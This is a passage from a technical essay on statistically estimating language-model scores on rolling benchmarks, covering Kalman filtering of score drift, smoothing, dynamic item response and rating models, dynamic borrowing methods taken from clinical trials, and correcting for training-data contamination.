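These are exponential weights with λ = 1 − g, so a 2-point drift corresponds to a λ of 0.75, or a half-life of 2.4 windows. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives an equivalent formula and credits the connection to the economist John Muth. QuantEcon's lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Milton Friedman assumed in 1956 that people forecast their income with exponentially declining weights, but justified this only informally. In 1960 Muth looked for a process for which this rule would be the best possible forecast, and found that a random walk observed with independent noise is one. The lecture's numerical example has a drift of 1 and noise of 5, and its software returns a gain of 0.181, the same value the quadratic above gives.

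The power prior and the filter also have matching uncertainty. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which equals 1/g. The power-prior posterior therefore uses the equivalent of 1/g windows of items, and its variance is gs², the same as the filter's. The two methods agree exactly only after many windows. With the six constructed windows, the power prior with λ = 0.75 gives 54.7% ± 3.9 points and the filter gives 55.3% ± 3.6 points.

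We can also calculate the drift implied by a chosen λ. For λ = 0.7 and windows of 50 items, r is 0.3²/0.7 and the drift is 2.5 points per window. When we assumed that the differences between old and current scores were independent, the same λ corresponded to a 4.6-point difference for last month's window. Under a random walk, a smaller drift justifies the same discount because the steps accumulate. None of the older windows include the latest step, so averaging them cannot remove the error it causes.

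The filter also adjusts to unequal windows, which a fixed λ does not. With 500 items per window, s falls to 2.2 points, and the same 2-point drift gives a gain of 0.58 and a λ of 0.42. Old results get less weight because the larger batches make them less necessary. If three months pass between windows instead of one, the predict step adds the drift variance three times, and the gain for the next 50-item window rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

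### Choosing the drift

The estimate depends on the assumed drift about as much as the weighted score depended on λ.

| Assumed drift per window (points) | Long-run λ | Estimate for window 6 | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 57.0% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 56.5% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 55.3% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 52.6% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 48.0% | 6.0 |

Duffield and colleagues recommend estimating such parameters from past results by maximum likelihood. The filter makes this easy because it gives a variance for each prediction, so the analyst can sum the log probabilities of the new scores and find the drift that maximises the total. For the six constructed windows, the best value is about 3 points per window, but the likelihood is so flat that drifts of zero and 10 points both fall well inside the usual 95% limits. Six windows contain only five steps, so drift is as hard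 to estimate as τ was. With so few steps, it is better to report the estimate for several plausible drifts than to treat the best-fitting drift as known.

The drift may also change over time. Shephard lets r vary by running thousands of Kalman filters in parallel and favouring those that predict well, and applies the method to quarterly US inflation. Rolling benchmarks rarely have a long enough record for this method.

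### What can drift when the weights are frozen

A random walk is easy to justify for an online service that its developer keeps changing. A model with fixed, published weights can't improve or decline on its own, but the conditions of the test can still change.

Item difficulty can change, for example when the source of the items changes. Even small changes in phrasing matter. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewords benchmark problems without changing the correct answers and finds that some of a model's answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The paper calls this drift, although it occurs between wordings and not over time. In a rolling benchmark, a new question template could have a similar effect from one month to the next.

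The harness, the software that runs the test, can also change, as SWE-rebench's did in February 2026. When a language model grades the answers, an update to that judge can shift every score. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that when a judge's verdicts vary, the estimated success rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not just the tested system. They also run an agent with live web search on GAIA questions. Its results could differ a few months later because the web had changed, even with the same model, questions and judge. A company that hosts a frozen model can also add new filters or change the default settings.

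A random walk suits slow changes, such as a gradual shift in the source of items. Changes to a harness, judge or service usually happen on a particular day, so a smooth drift describes them badly. To distinguish the two kinds of change, evaluators can rerun the frozen model on an old window. Because the items and weights are unchanged, any systematic difference must come from the harness, the judge, the service or outside information such as web pages.

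### Placing the drift on difficulty

If the weights are frozen and the items are getting harder, the drift belongs to difficulty:

$$y_{mw}=a_m-d_w+e_{mw},\qquad d_w=d_{w-1}+v_w,\quad v_w\sim\text{Normal}(0,q)$$

For a single model, the expected score a − d still follows a random walk with variance q. The predict and update steps, the gain and the estimate of 55.3% all stay the same, so we can't tell from one model's record whether ability or difficulty is moving. If difficulty is what moves, and we set it to zero for the first window, the model's constant ability is its expected score on that window, which we estimate at 58.2% from all six windows. Window 6 is then about 2.9 points harder than window 1.

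With several models, the two versions have different consequences because every model meets the same items.

| | Drift on each model's ability | Drift on shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Step variance of one model's expected score | q | q |
| Step variance of the gap between two models | 2q | 0 |
| A bad month for model A | lowers A's expected score only | lowers every model's expected score |

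The second row matters most for rankings. In the constructed comparison of models A and B, the paired difference had a standard error of about 7.1 points per window. If only difficulty drifts, the gap between the models is constant and complete pooling of the differences is correct. The standard error of the pooled estimate then falls to 2.9 points after six windows and 1.4 after two years. If each model's ability drifts independently by 2 points per window, the gap drifts too, and the standard error of its estimated current value levels off at about 4 points, even with more windows.

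When ability and difficulty both drift, one model's score drifts with variance q_a + q_d, where q_a is the variance from ability and q_d the variance from difficulty, but the gap between two models drifts with variance 2q_a. An analyst can therefore estimate q_a and q_d separately by comparing how much scores and gaps move, provided that changes in difficulty affect all models equally. The effect of a receding training cutoff differs between models, so it would appear in the gaps as a loss of ability.

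### Filtering and smoothing

A filter estimates each window's true score from that window and the earlier ones. Smoothing also uses the later windows. It starts at the newest window and works backwards, correcting each filtered estimate by part of what later data revealed:

$$\tilde\theta_w=\hat\theta_w+\frac{V_w}{V_w+q}\,(\tilde\theta_{w+1}-\hat\theta_w)$$

where the tilde marks a smoothed estimate. For window 5, the fraction is 13.9/17.9, or 0.78. The smoothed estimate for window 6 is 4.1 points below the filtered estimate for window 5, so the latter comes down by 3.2 points. The table shows the results for a 2-point drift.

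| Window | Score | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62.0% ± 7.0 | 58.2% ± 3.6 |
| 2 | 56% | 58.9% ± 5.0 | 57.8% ± 3.3 |
| 3 | 66% | 61.6% ± 4.3 | 57.7% ± 3.2 |
| 4 | 54% | 59.2% ± 3.9 | 56.8% ± 3.2 |
| 5 | 60% | 59.4% ± 3.7 | 56.2% ± 3.3 |
| 6 | 44% | 55.3% ± 3.6 | 55.3% ± 3.6 |

The two columns agree for the latest window because no later data exist. Smoothed estimates are more precise for the past, so they are better for charting a model's history. Filtered estimates are the right choice for testing how well a leaderboard would have predicted the next month, since smoothed estimates already use that month's data.

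The smoothed column falls steadily from 58% to 55%, but the first five scores show no such decline. The low sixth score causes almost all of the fall, because the random-walk assumption spreads its effect over the months before it. A reader of the chart could easily conclude that the model had been declining for half a year.

### Results that arrive late

On a forecasting benchmark, answers become known weeks or months after the forecasts, and ForecastBench updates its scores every night as questions resolve. A late result should count towards the window in which the forecaster answered, because it is evidence about the forecaster's ability at that time. The analyst adds the result to that window and reruns the filter from there onward, using only the stored scores and without retesting the model.

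If the results of window 4 arrived after those of window 6, the estimate for window 6 would be 55.9% ± 3.8 points without them and 55.3% ± 3.6 points once they were inserted in chronological order. Window 4 would then have 16% of the weight in the current estimate. Treating it as a new seventh window would give it 28% of the weight.

A partly resolved window can be treated as a smaller window. With 20 of 50 results known, its standard error is about 11 points, and the long-run gain of 0.25 falls to 0.12 for that update. But this assumes that the early results are a fair sample of the window, which is often false. A question about whether something will happen before December can resolve in October only if it has already happened. Early results therefore include too many events that occurred, which makes forecasters who tend to give high probabilities look better than they are. The filter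 can't correct this selection, but it can be avoided by scoring only questions with a fixed resolution date or by waiting until a whole group has resolved.

### Dynamic item response models

The Kalman filter described so far works on window scores in percentage points. A dynamic item response model applies the same idea to single answers on the log-odds scale. In its simplest form it is the Rasch model with an ability that takes a random step between windows:

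$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_{mw}-b_i,\qquad \theta_{mw}=\theta_{m,w-1}+u_{mw}$$

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)*, split a student's ability into a trend shared by the whole class and a personal deviation from it, each with its own random walk. They tested this on simulated data, with 150 students answering 10 items in each of 100 sessions. The full model's mean squared error was 0.216. Without the shared trend, the error was 0.270 with a single drift variance for all students and 0.260 with a separate variance for each student. The full model's 95% intervals contained the true ability 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the model with separate variances and no shared trend. The simulated students followed the full model's assumptions, which gave it an advantage.

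This split is a useful template for a rolling benchmark, where the common trend could represent window difficulty with its sign reversed. Lee and colleagues can interpret the trend as learning because the learning platform had already calibrated the difficulty of every item. New items in a rolling benchmark have no such calibration, so the analyst has to decide whether the trend reflects a change in the models or in the items, for example by assuming that models with fixed weights have constant ability.

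In the same paper, smoothing makes real data from a reading platform harder to interpret. One fifth-grade student scored low on full-length tests until a jump on the last one, but the model placed the improvement some weeks earlier. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that short quizzes had already captured the gain. However, the model fits the whole series at once, so the final jump would also have raised the estimates for earlier weeks. A filtered estimate would show how early the quizzes indicated the gain.

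Random walks have a further problem, which Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025) call variance explosion in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*. If ability starts with prior variance C and each step adds σ², the prior variance after t steps is C + tσ², which grows without limit. Late in a long series, the prior barely constrains the estimate, and a few lopsided results can push it to an extreme. Chen and colleagues cite as an example the Martin–Quinn scores, which measure the ideology of US Supreme Court justices and can become extreme at the end of a justice's career.

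Regular, informative data limit this growth in uncertainty, which is why the standard deviation in the filter above levels off at 3.5 points. On a benchmark, the problem would mainly affect models that miss many windows and models that solve nearly every item, since a perfect score sets no upper limit on ability. With a 2-point drift, two years without a test would raise the standard deviation from 3.5 to 10.4 points. That increase is sensible for an online service, or for predicting a frozen model's score on today's items, but not for estimating the frozen model's ability, which hasn't changed.

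One remedy pulls ability part of the way back towards a mean μ at every step:

$$\theta_w=\mu+\varphi\,(\theta_{w-1}-\mu)+u_w,\qquad \varphi=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2/C}$$

The prior variance then stays at C. With φ = 1 this is the random walk, and with φ = 0 every window is an independent draw around μ, as in the two-level hierarchical model. With φ between 0 and 1, each window resembles its neighbours but tends to return to μ.

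Chen and colleagues object that this discounts the information in earlier observations. They use a Gaussian process instead, a prior over whole curves that keeps the variance constant and makes the path smooth. They also argue that step-by-step models make it hard to use future observations, but a smoothing algorithm lets those models use them, so the case for the Gaussian process rests mainly on its constant variance and smoother paths. If a developer keeps improving a service, a prior that pulls estimates back toward a fixed mean will tend to underestimate the latest version.

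### Rating systems with explicit uncertainty

Rating systems for chess and video games have dealt with changing ability for decades, since players improve, decline and take breaks. In the Elo system, a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, in proportion to how surprising the result was. The step size is fixed in advance (10, 20 or 40 in international chess, depending on experience), much like a filter with a constant gain. Elo stores no measure of uncertainty, but according to Duffield and colleagues, its predictions are often surprisingly hard to improve on.

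Glicko adds a standard deviation to each rating, and its updates closely resemble those of a Kalman filter. An uncertain rating moves further after each result than an established one. TrueSkill originally assumed constant skill. TrueSkill Through Time lets skill follow a random walk and smooths backwards, so a later result can revise the estimate of a player's skill years earlier. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) derives rating algorithms by successively simplifying a general filter and uses this framework to compare Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill.

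A rating system can treat a test item as an opponent and a correct answer as a win. Most rating systems store each player's rating separately and ignore correlations between ratings so that they can handle huge numbers of players. But when difficulty drifts, the errors in all the models' estimated scores are correlated because the models were tested on the same harder items. Ignoring these correlations would discard the information that distinguishes a harder window from a weaker model. A benchmark with thirty models is small enough to store all of them.

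### Sequential evaluation of language models

Recent sequential Bayesian methods for language models mostly update within a single evaluation. Kher and colleagues give each prompt in a fixed set its own Beta distribution for the chance of success. After every run, they update the posterior for that prompt and then choose the prompt expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. An agent passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions in a single run, but repeated runs indicated that only about six had a success rate above 90%. On the two agent benchmarks, choosing prompts this way needed 43–44% fewer runs than cycling through them equally.

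This is the plain update without drift, applied to repeated runs of the same prompts. It is reasonable for a test that lasts a few days, but if evaluators continued it for a year on a changing service, the oldest runs would still count as much as the newest. Hofmann and colleagues also adapt an evaluation as it proceeds, but they choose among items with known parameters and treat ability as constant.

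*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) models movement with a hidden Markov model, in which a system switches between a small number of unobserved states with fixed probabilities. It updates a reliability score as an LLM writes out its reasoning. The method has predict and update steps, but each window is a stretch of one answer rather than a month of test items.

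Hariri and colleagues simulated the closest case to updating across time, using results from an old version of a model as the prior for a new one. They simulated eight models on 30 questions and altered them at random 50,000 times, which changed the ranking in about 86% of cases. A few old trials per question improved the ranking when new trials were scarce. With 16 old trials per question, the prior helped at first but hurt as new trials accumulated, because it outweighed better evidence.

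A predict step between versions would limit this damage. Suppose the average scores of successive versions typically differ by 5 points. The prior for the new version then has a standard deviation of at least 5 points, however many old results there are. For a model that scores near 50%, such a prior carries no more information than 100 new answers (0.25/0.05²).

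## Borrowing less when old and new windows disagree

A fixed λ or drift variance gives an old window the same weight whether or not its results agree with the new ones. Statisticians who reuse data from earlier clinical trials often use dynamic borrowing instead, which gives old results more weight when they agree with the new ones and less when they don't. An estimated τ also depends on how much the windows disagree, but it discounts every old window equally.

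### From control groups to windows

Researchers running a randomised trial can add control patients from earlier trials of the same disease to their current control group, and so recruit fewer new ones. In *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026) define prior-data conflict as the discrepancy between historical and current controls. They distinguish conflict with the whole collection of old sources from conflict with particular sources. The constructed data show the first kind, since the five older windows agree with one another and the latest is 15.6 points below their average.

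According to *Minimizing control group allocation in randomized trials using dynamic borrowing*, the amount borrowed from old studies depends on their number and size, how much they vary, the size of the current control group and how much its results differ from theirs. Each of these factors has a counterpart in refresh windows, and the sample sizes can also be similar. For example, Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues (2026), in *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, simulated animal studies with a yes-or-no outcome and between 5 and 100 historical control groups of 50 animals each.

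A trial, however, borrows only for the control arm, and the main danger is a type I error, declaring a useless treatment effective. Someone estimating one model's current score has no second arm, so the error of the estimate matters more than a type I error. The closest match to a trial would be comparing a new model that took only the latest window with an older model that took all six. Borrowing the older model's past scores would be risky there, because a harder latest window would lower the new model's score but not those past scores. Using the paired difference on the latest window avoids this problem.

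Trials also record patients' characteristics and can adjust for them. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* (Jesse, Uschner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which shifts in a recorded characteristic had no obvious effect on the type I error rate, while unrecorded shifts clearly raised it for some methods. Benchmark items come with a topic, a source and a date, but usually without a known difficulty, so much of the variation between windows is unrecorded. Old test items can also leak, whereas a patient's old result stays valid as a record.

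### The robust mixture prior

The robust mixture prior is the most widely used of these methods, according to Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, perhaps because convenient software exists for it. It combines two priors for today's true score θ:

$$\pi(\theta)=w\,\pi_{old}(\theta)+(1-w)\,\pi_{vague}(\theta)$$

The first component applies if the old windows are still relevant, and the second applies if they are not. The analyst chooses the starting weight w, the prior probability that the old evidence is relevant.

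For the constructed data, the old component is Beta(150, 102), the posterior from the five older windows. The vague component is the flat Beta(1, 1), and both start with a weight of one half. The next step is to calculate how probable each component made the new result of 22 right out of 50. For a Beta(a, b) component, the probability of k right answers out of n is

$$m=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,\,b)}$$

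where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one. The old component gave the result a probability of 0.01344. The flat component makes all 51 possible counts equally likely, so it gave 1/51, or 0.01961. Bayes' theorem then updates the weight on the old component:

$$\tilde w=\frac{w\,m_{old}}{w\,m_{old}+(1-w)\,m_{vague}}=\frac{0.01344}{0.01344+0.01961}=0.407$$

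Updating each component on the new answers gives the same posteriors as complete pooling (mean 57.0%) and the latest window alone (mean 44.2%). The estimate is the weighted average of these means, 0.407 × 57.0% + 0.593 × 44.2% = 49.4%.

Here, adding 250 old answers makes the result less certain, raising the posterior standard deviation from 6.8 points for the latest window alone to 8.4 points. The posterior has one peak near 44% and another near 57%, and the estimate of 49.4% lies close to the dip between them. Weru and colleagues measure such a split by dividing the density at the lower peak by the density at the dip, and treat values above two as a sign of strong separation. The value here is about 1.3, so the split is mild, but reporting both components with their weights would still be more informative than 49.4% alone.

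The next table keeps the old evidence and the starting weights the same and varies the latest result.

| Latest window | Weight on old evidence | Estimate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 (60%) | 0.84 | 59.6% | 3.7 |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 0.71 | 55.6% | 5.7 |
| 22 of 50 (44%) | 0.41 | 49.4% | 8.4 |
| 20 of 50 (40%) | 0.18 | 43.2% | 8.7 |
| 17 of 50 (34%) | 0.02 | 35.1% | 7.1 |

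The mixture nearly halves the uncertainty when the old and new windows agree, and gives the old windows almost no weight when they disagree strongly. With a larger latest window, the weight on the old evidence would fall faster as disagreement grows. If the model had scored the same 44% on 200 items, that weight would be 0.04.

### How vague the vague component should be

The result depends heavily on the flat prior, even though a flat prior looks like a neutral choice. The table below shows the same calculation for the actual result of 22 out of 50 with different second components.

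| Second component | Weight on old evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(6, 4), centred on 60% | 0.32 | 49.9% |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.41 | 49.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.51 | 50.7% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.97 | 56.6% |

The last component is meant to express ignorance, but it puts nearly all its probability on scores very close to 0 or 100%. It predicts 22 out of 50 so badly that the mixture favors the old evidence, even if that evidence fits poorly too. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. The Beta(6, 4) component spreads its probability over scores that a changed model might plausibly have, so it gains weight more easily when the windows disagree.

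*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2026) shows that the paradox comes from holding the starting weight fixed while the vague component's variance grows. In its example, a trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls borrows from historical data worth 100 patients. Under small and moderate conflict, a starting weight of 0.5 with a vague component worth one patient behaves almost the same as a starting weight of 0.112 with a component worth 1/64 of a patient. The highest type I error rate was about 17% in both cases, against a nominal 5%. Power, the chance of detecting a real effect, rose from 60% to 80% when old and new data agreed.

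The two versions differ under extreme conflict, where the error rate was 99% with the one-patient component and 5.7% with the vaguer one. This runaway error can't occur with right-or-wrong items because their scores stay between 0 and 100%. The choice of component still matters, though. In Ratta and colleagues' simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the common Beta(0.5, 0.5) component had a maximum error rate roughly 6% higher than vaguer components with matched starting weights.

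### Other ways to adapt the weight

The simplest adaptive rule tests whether old and new data differ and pools them completely if the difference is not significant. With 22 right answers in the latest window, the difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.04), so the rule discards the old windows and the estimate is 44%. One more right answer would raise p to 0.08, and the estimate would jump to 57%. *PPD-CPP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises this "all-or-none" borrowing because it loses power when it wrongly discards old data and causes false positives when it wrongly pools them.

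Exponential weighting fixes the power on the old likelihood in advance, whereas an adaptive power prior treats it as an unknown with its own prior. It then gives more weight to powers that would have predicted the new result well. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance* that the analyst must rescale the discounted prior so that it integrates to one at every power. Without this step, a prior on the power that was meant to be uninformative can become informative. The rescaling constant is a beta function for right-or-wrong items, but software has to approximate it for most other models.

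With a uniform prior, the average power on the five old windows starts at 0.50 and falls only to 0.42 after the latest result. The estimate is about 53%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the latest window had matched the others exactly, with 30 right out of 50, the average power would have risen only to 0.54. A single new window therefore provides very little information about the power. Wang and colleagues report the same weakness in trials, where vague priors on the power can discount old data too much even when the old and new data agree. Their method calculates the power directly from a measure of agreement, using an S-shaped curve that they calibrate without looking at the old data.

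The commensurate prior for the new score is centred on the old score, and its width depends on the gap between the two. A wide prior leaves the new score to be estimated mostly from the new data, while a narrow one amounts to pooling. The analyst estimates the width together with the scores, but one old source and one new one give only one gap to estimate it from, so the prior on the width probably matters even more than the prior on τ does with six windows.

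Self-adapting mixtures use the new data to set the starting weight of a robust mixture. They compare the likelihood of the new result if the score hasn't moved with its likelihood if the score has moved by an important amount chosen by the analyst. If that amount is 10 points, the likelihood ratio for the constructed data is 0.12, which gives a starting weight of 0.10. The ordinary update then lowers the weight to 0.07, and the estimate is 45%. The self-adapting mixture reacts much more strongly than the standard one, partly because it uses the new data twice.

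Multisource exchangeability models list every way of grouping the sources into sets with equal true scores and weight each grouping by how well it fits. Jesse and colleagues include a version that raises each old source's likelihood to the probability that it matches the current one. If the five old windows form one source, that probability is 0.407, the same as the updated mixture weight, but the estimate is 54.4% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The mixture averages two separate estimates, while this version counts the 250 old answers as 102 current ones, which hides the disagreement between old and new windows. Treating all six windows as separate sources would give 203 possible groupings.

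Ohigashi and colleagues review several methods that discount each old source separately. One gives each source its own bias, with a prior under which most biases are close to zero and a few are large. This suits a benchmark where one old window was faulty. It suits the constructed data less well, because a drop in the newest window makes all five old windows conflict with it. Ohigashi and colleagues recommend reporting how much an analysis borrowed, overall and from each source, since methods with similar estimates can borrow very different amounts.

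### Gains and error rates in simulated trials

In simulation studies, dynamic borrowing consistently improves precision when old and new data match, but conflict between them can raise error rates well above their nominal level. Both effects vary widely in size with the design. Jesse and colleagues compared three methods developed by others, in trials with 60 treated patients and 30 controls. When old and new patients had no unrecorded differences, the average gain in power was 9.3% for a commensurate prior, 7.7% for a method based on regression trees and 5.3% for the exchangeability model.

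The commensurate prior had the largest gain but was also the most vulnerable to conflict. Its type I error rate, nominally 2.5%, averaged 2.9% with no unrecorded shift and 6.2% when the shift was a third of the outcome's standard deviation. For a model that scores near 60% on a benchmark, a shift of that relative size would be about 16 percentage points. The exchangeability model's error rate reached only 3.7%. The tree method's error rate hardly rose, but Jesse and colleagues suspect that it borrowed little and gained most of its power by adjusting for patients' characteristics.

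Menssen and colleagues found both a larger benefit and a larger harm from borrowing. In most scenarios without conflict, robust priors let them cut the current control group from 50 animals to 10 and keep the power of the standard design. But when the current control rate was 1.5 times the historical one, the chance of at least one false alarm across the dose groups reached about 30% in the worst case, against a nominal 5%. Under conflict, robust priors controlled this error satisfactorily only when the historical groups already varied a lot. Borrowing from old windows is therefore most likely to mislead when those windows agree closely, as the first five do here, and the newest window really is different.

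Simple pooling did worse. In one real study that Menssen and colleagues reanalysed, the control group and the first treatment group each had tumours in 4 of 50 animals. With both complete pooling and the test-then-pool rule, the treatment appeared to increase the risk, because tumours were less common in the historical controls.

### Moderate disagreement is hard to detect

The main objection to dynamic borrowing is that it works worst when old and new scores differ moderately, which is when an analyst most needs it. A moderate difference is large enough to bias the estimate but too small to detect with 50 items. Any of these methods can detect a very large difference, and borrowing does little harm when the scores are almost the same. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* concludes that observed data usually provide limited information about how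 much studies differ. It recommends dynamic borrowing only where researchers can rule out large differences in advance, or else methods that perform well over a wide range of differences.

Suppose that, in the constructed data, the model's true score has dropped from about 60% to 50%. The latest window would then contain 23 or more right answers 76% of the time, and nearly all of those results would raise the weight on the old evidence above its starting value of 0.5. On average, the weight would rise to 0.62. The mixture would usually give the old windows more weight after a real drop of 10 points, because a score near 50% is more probable under a component based on the old average of 60% than under one that treats every score as equally likely.

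The next table gives the root mean squared error, in points, for today's score. The calculation fixes the old results at 149 out of 250 and averages over every possible result in the new window. In the last column, the old component counts as 50 answers instead of 250.

| True current score | Latest window only | Complete pooling | Robust mixture | Mixture with capped old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
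| 60% | 6.9 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 6.9 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 24.7 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The mixture's error is highest near a 20-point drop and then declines, as Weru and colleagues found for trials. So the objection is correct about detection, but the resulting error is limited. Even after a 10-point drop, which it usually fails to detect, the mixture is as accurate as the latest window alone, and its worst error in the table is far below that of complete pooling. The mixture is a reasonable choice for someone who expects changes of a few points a month, but a poor one for someone who needs to know whether a model has just lost 15 or 20 points.

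### Caps and calibration in advance

Adaptive rules have the same limit as fixed weights. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth found in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (2019) that borrowing typically cannot increase power when the type I error rate is strictly controlled.

One option is to cap the amount borrowed. In two of the methods that Jesse and colleagues tested, the total weight of the historical controls equals, on average, the size of the current control group, however many historical patients there are. Quadrupling the historical sample from 30 to 120 raised the commensurate prior's gain in power only from 8.4% to 10.3%. The last column of the table above shows the results of applying such a cap to the benchmark. The cap loses some precision when nothing has changed but reduces the error after drops of 10 or 20 points. After a 30-point drop,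 the capped version is slightly worse because its old component makes a less precise prediction and is therefore harder to reject.

Another approach is to assume a maximum difference between old and new windows in advance, as in the cautious interval for a fixed λ. Weru and colleagues calculated how much power borrowing adds under such a limit in a trial with 20 patients per arm and 15 historical controls, compared with an ordinary test calibrated to the same error rate. If old and new means differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations, borrowing added up to 9.8 percentage points of power. With a limit of 0.5 standard deviations, it added only 0.8 points. For a benchmark score near 60%, these limits correspond to differences of about 5 and 24 percentage points. Kimura and Tamano choose the amount of borrowing that maximizes worst-case power within the stated limit.

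Ratta and colleagues suggest calibrating the starting weight by asking experts which new result would leave them undecided about whether the old data are relevant, and then working backwards from that result. With a flat component and equal starting weights, the undecided result is a score near 46%, about 14 points below the old average. An evaluator who would be undecided at 50% should start with a weight of 0.29 on the old windows. The actual result of 22 out of 50 then lowers that weight to 0.22 and gives an estimate of 47.0%.

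*A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials*, from an industry working group, advises researchers to simulate the candidate methods at the design stage because no single method works in every situation. Checking methods in advance is easier for a benchmark than for most trials. A window of 50 items has only 51 possible scores, so evaluators can calculate the exact estimate for each one and publish the list before the new items are released.

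## Stale and contaminated items in the pool

Dynamic borrowing responds to disagreement between old and new windows, whatever its cause. If a model has trained on the old items, its old scores are too high, but an adaptive rule uses only the gap between windows, which could equally come from an easier month or an earlier version of the model. Dates add information that is missing from the scores, because every item has a publication date and most models have a stated training cutoff.

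### Contamination by model and item

An item is exposed for a model if it was public before the model's training cutoff. Exposure therefore depends on both the item and the model, which is why SWE-rebench's red marks do too. The same window can be clean for the older models on a leaderboard and exposed for the newer ones.

In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group of test takers than for another group of equal ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat contamination as a case of this. In the Rasch model, it can take the form of an extra term for the pair:

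$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_m-b_i+c\,E_{mi}$$

Here E is 1 if item i is exposed for model m and 0 otherwise, and c is the benefit of exposure. Ability θ and difficulty b can't represent this benefit, because θ applies to all of a model's items and b applies to all models.

Contamination depends on when an item's answer became public, which can be earlier than the window. SWE-rebench collects problems that developers have already fixed on GitHub, so the fixes are online before the window exists. A model can also learn an answer without seeing the item. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies forecasting questions, whose outcomes a model can learn from news reports. New items can also overlap with older text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that a recent publication date alone doesn't make a test set free of contamination.

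### The bias in a pooled score

Suppose the cutoff of the model in the constructed data falls between windows 4 and 5, and exposure adds 10 points to its score on each of the first four windows. As with a real change in the score, the bias is the exposure effect times the exposed windows' share of the weight:

$$\text{bias}=c\times\frac{\sum_{\text{exposed}}\lambda^{age_w}n_w}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda^{age_w}n_w}$$

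Complete pooling weights all six windows equally, and four of them are exposed, so the bias is 10 × 4/6, or 6.7 points. With λ = 0.7, the exposed windows have 1.241 of a total weight of 2.941, so the bias is 4.2 points. The total error in the table combines bias and standard error, and assumes that the model's true score was otherwise constant.

| Estimate | Weight on exposed windows | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
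|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 67% | 6.7 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.7 | 42% | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.5 | 24% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Windows 5 and 6 only | 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Time weighting reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With λ = 0.7, three more clean windows would lower the bias to 1.3 points. But the next model will probably have a later cutoff, so its bias will start high again.

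Contamination distorts comparisons by just as much. If an older model has equal ability but a cutoff before window 1, complete pooling puts the newer model 6.7 points ahead, although both answered the same 300 items. Paired differences don't remove this bias, because they cancel the item difficulty that both models face but not the exposure that only the newer one has. The two-way model also gives a 6.7-point lead. If half the models on the leaderboard are exposed, it also makes the first four windows look 5 points easier than they are.

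### Dropping or discounting exposed items

The simplest remedy is a cutoff mask, which drops every item that was public before the model's cutoff. In the constructed data, the mask leaves windows 5 and 6, where the model got 52 of 100 items right. This gives an estimate of 52.0% with a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 2.9 without the mask. If exposure adds less than about 6 points, the mask adds more error by reducing precision than it removes by reducing bias, at least when estimating a single model's score.

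Masking also leaves the models with different sets of items. The older model keeps all 300, the newer one keeps 100, and a model whose cutoff falls after window 6 has no score until window 7. Comparing their scores requires correcting for item difficulty, for example with the two-way model, and that correction depends on the windows that are clean for both models being compared. The newest models, usually the ones of most interest, have the fewest clean items.

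An analyst can instead keep exposed items at a reduced weight that depends on exposure, not age. For an old model, old windows that were never exposed then keep full weight, whereas exponential weighting would discount them needlessly. With a 10-point effect, the best weight for an exposed item in the example is about 0.11, which gives a total error of 4.5 points. With a 5-point effect, the best weight is 0.34. The gain over a mask is small when the effect is large, and choosing the weight requires some idea of the effect's size.

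### Estimating the exposure effect

A model with a pre-cutoff effect estimates c along with the score. For one model with a constant true score θ, the two groups of windows give

$$y_{exposed}=\theta+c+e_1,\qquad y_{clean}=\theta+e_2$$

The first four windows have 119 correct answers out of 200, or 59.5%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The last two average 52.0%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. The estimated exposure effect is therefore 7.5 points, with a standard error of 6.1. This is compatible with no effect and with an effect of almost 20 points.

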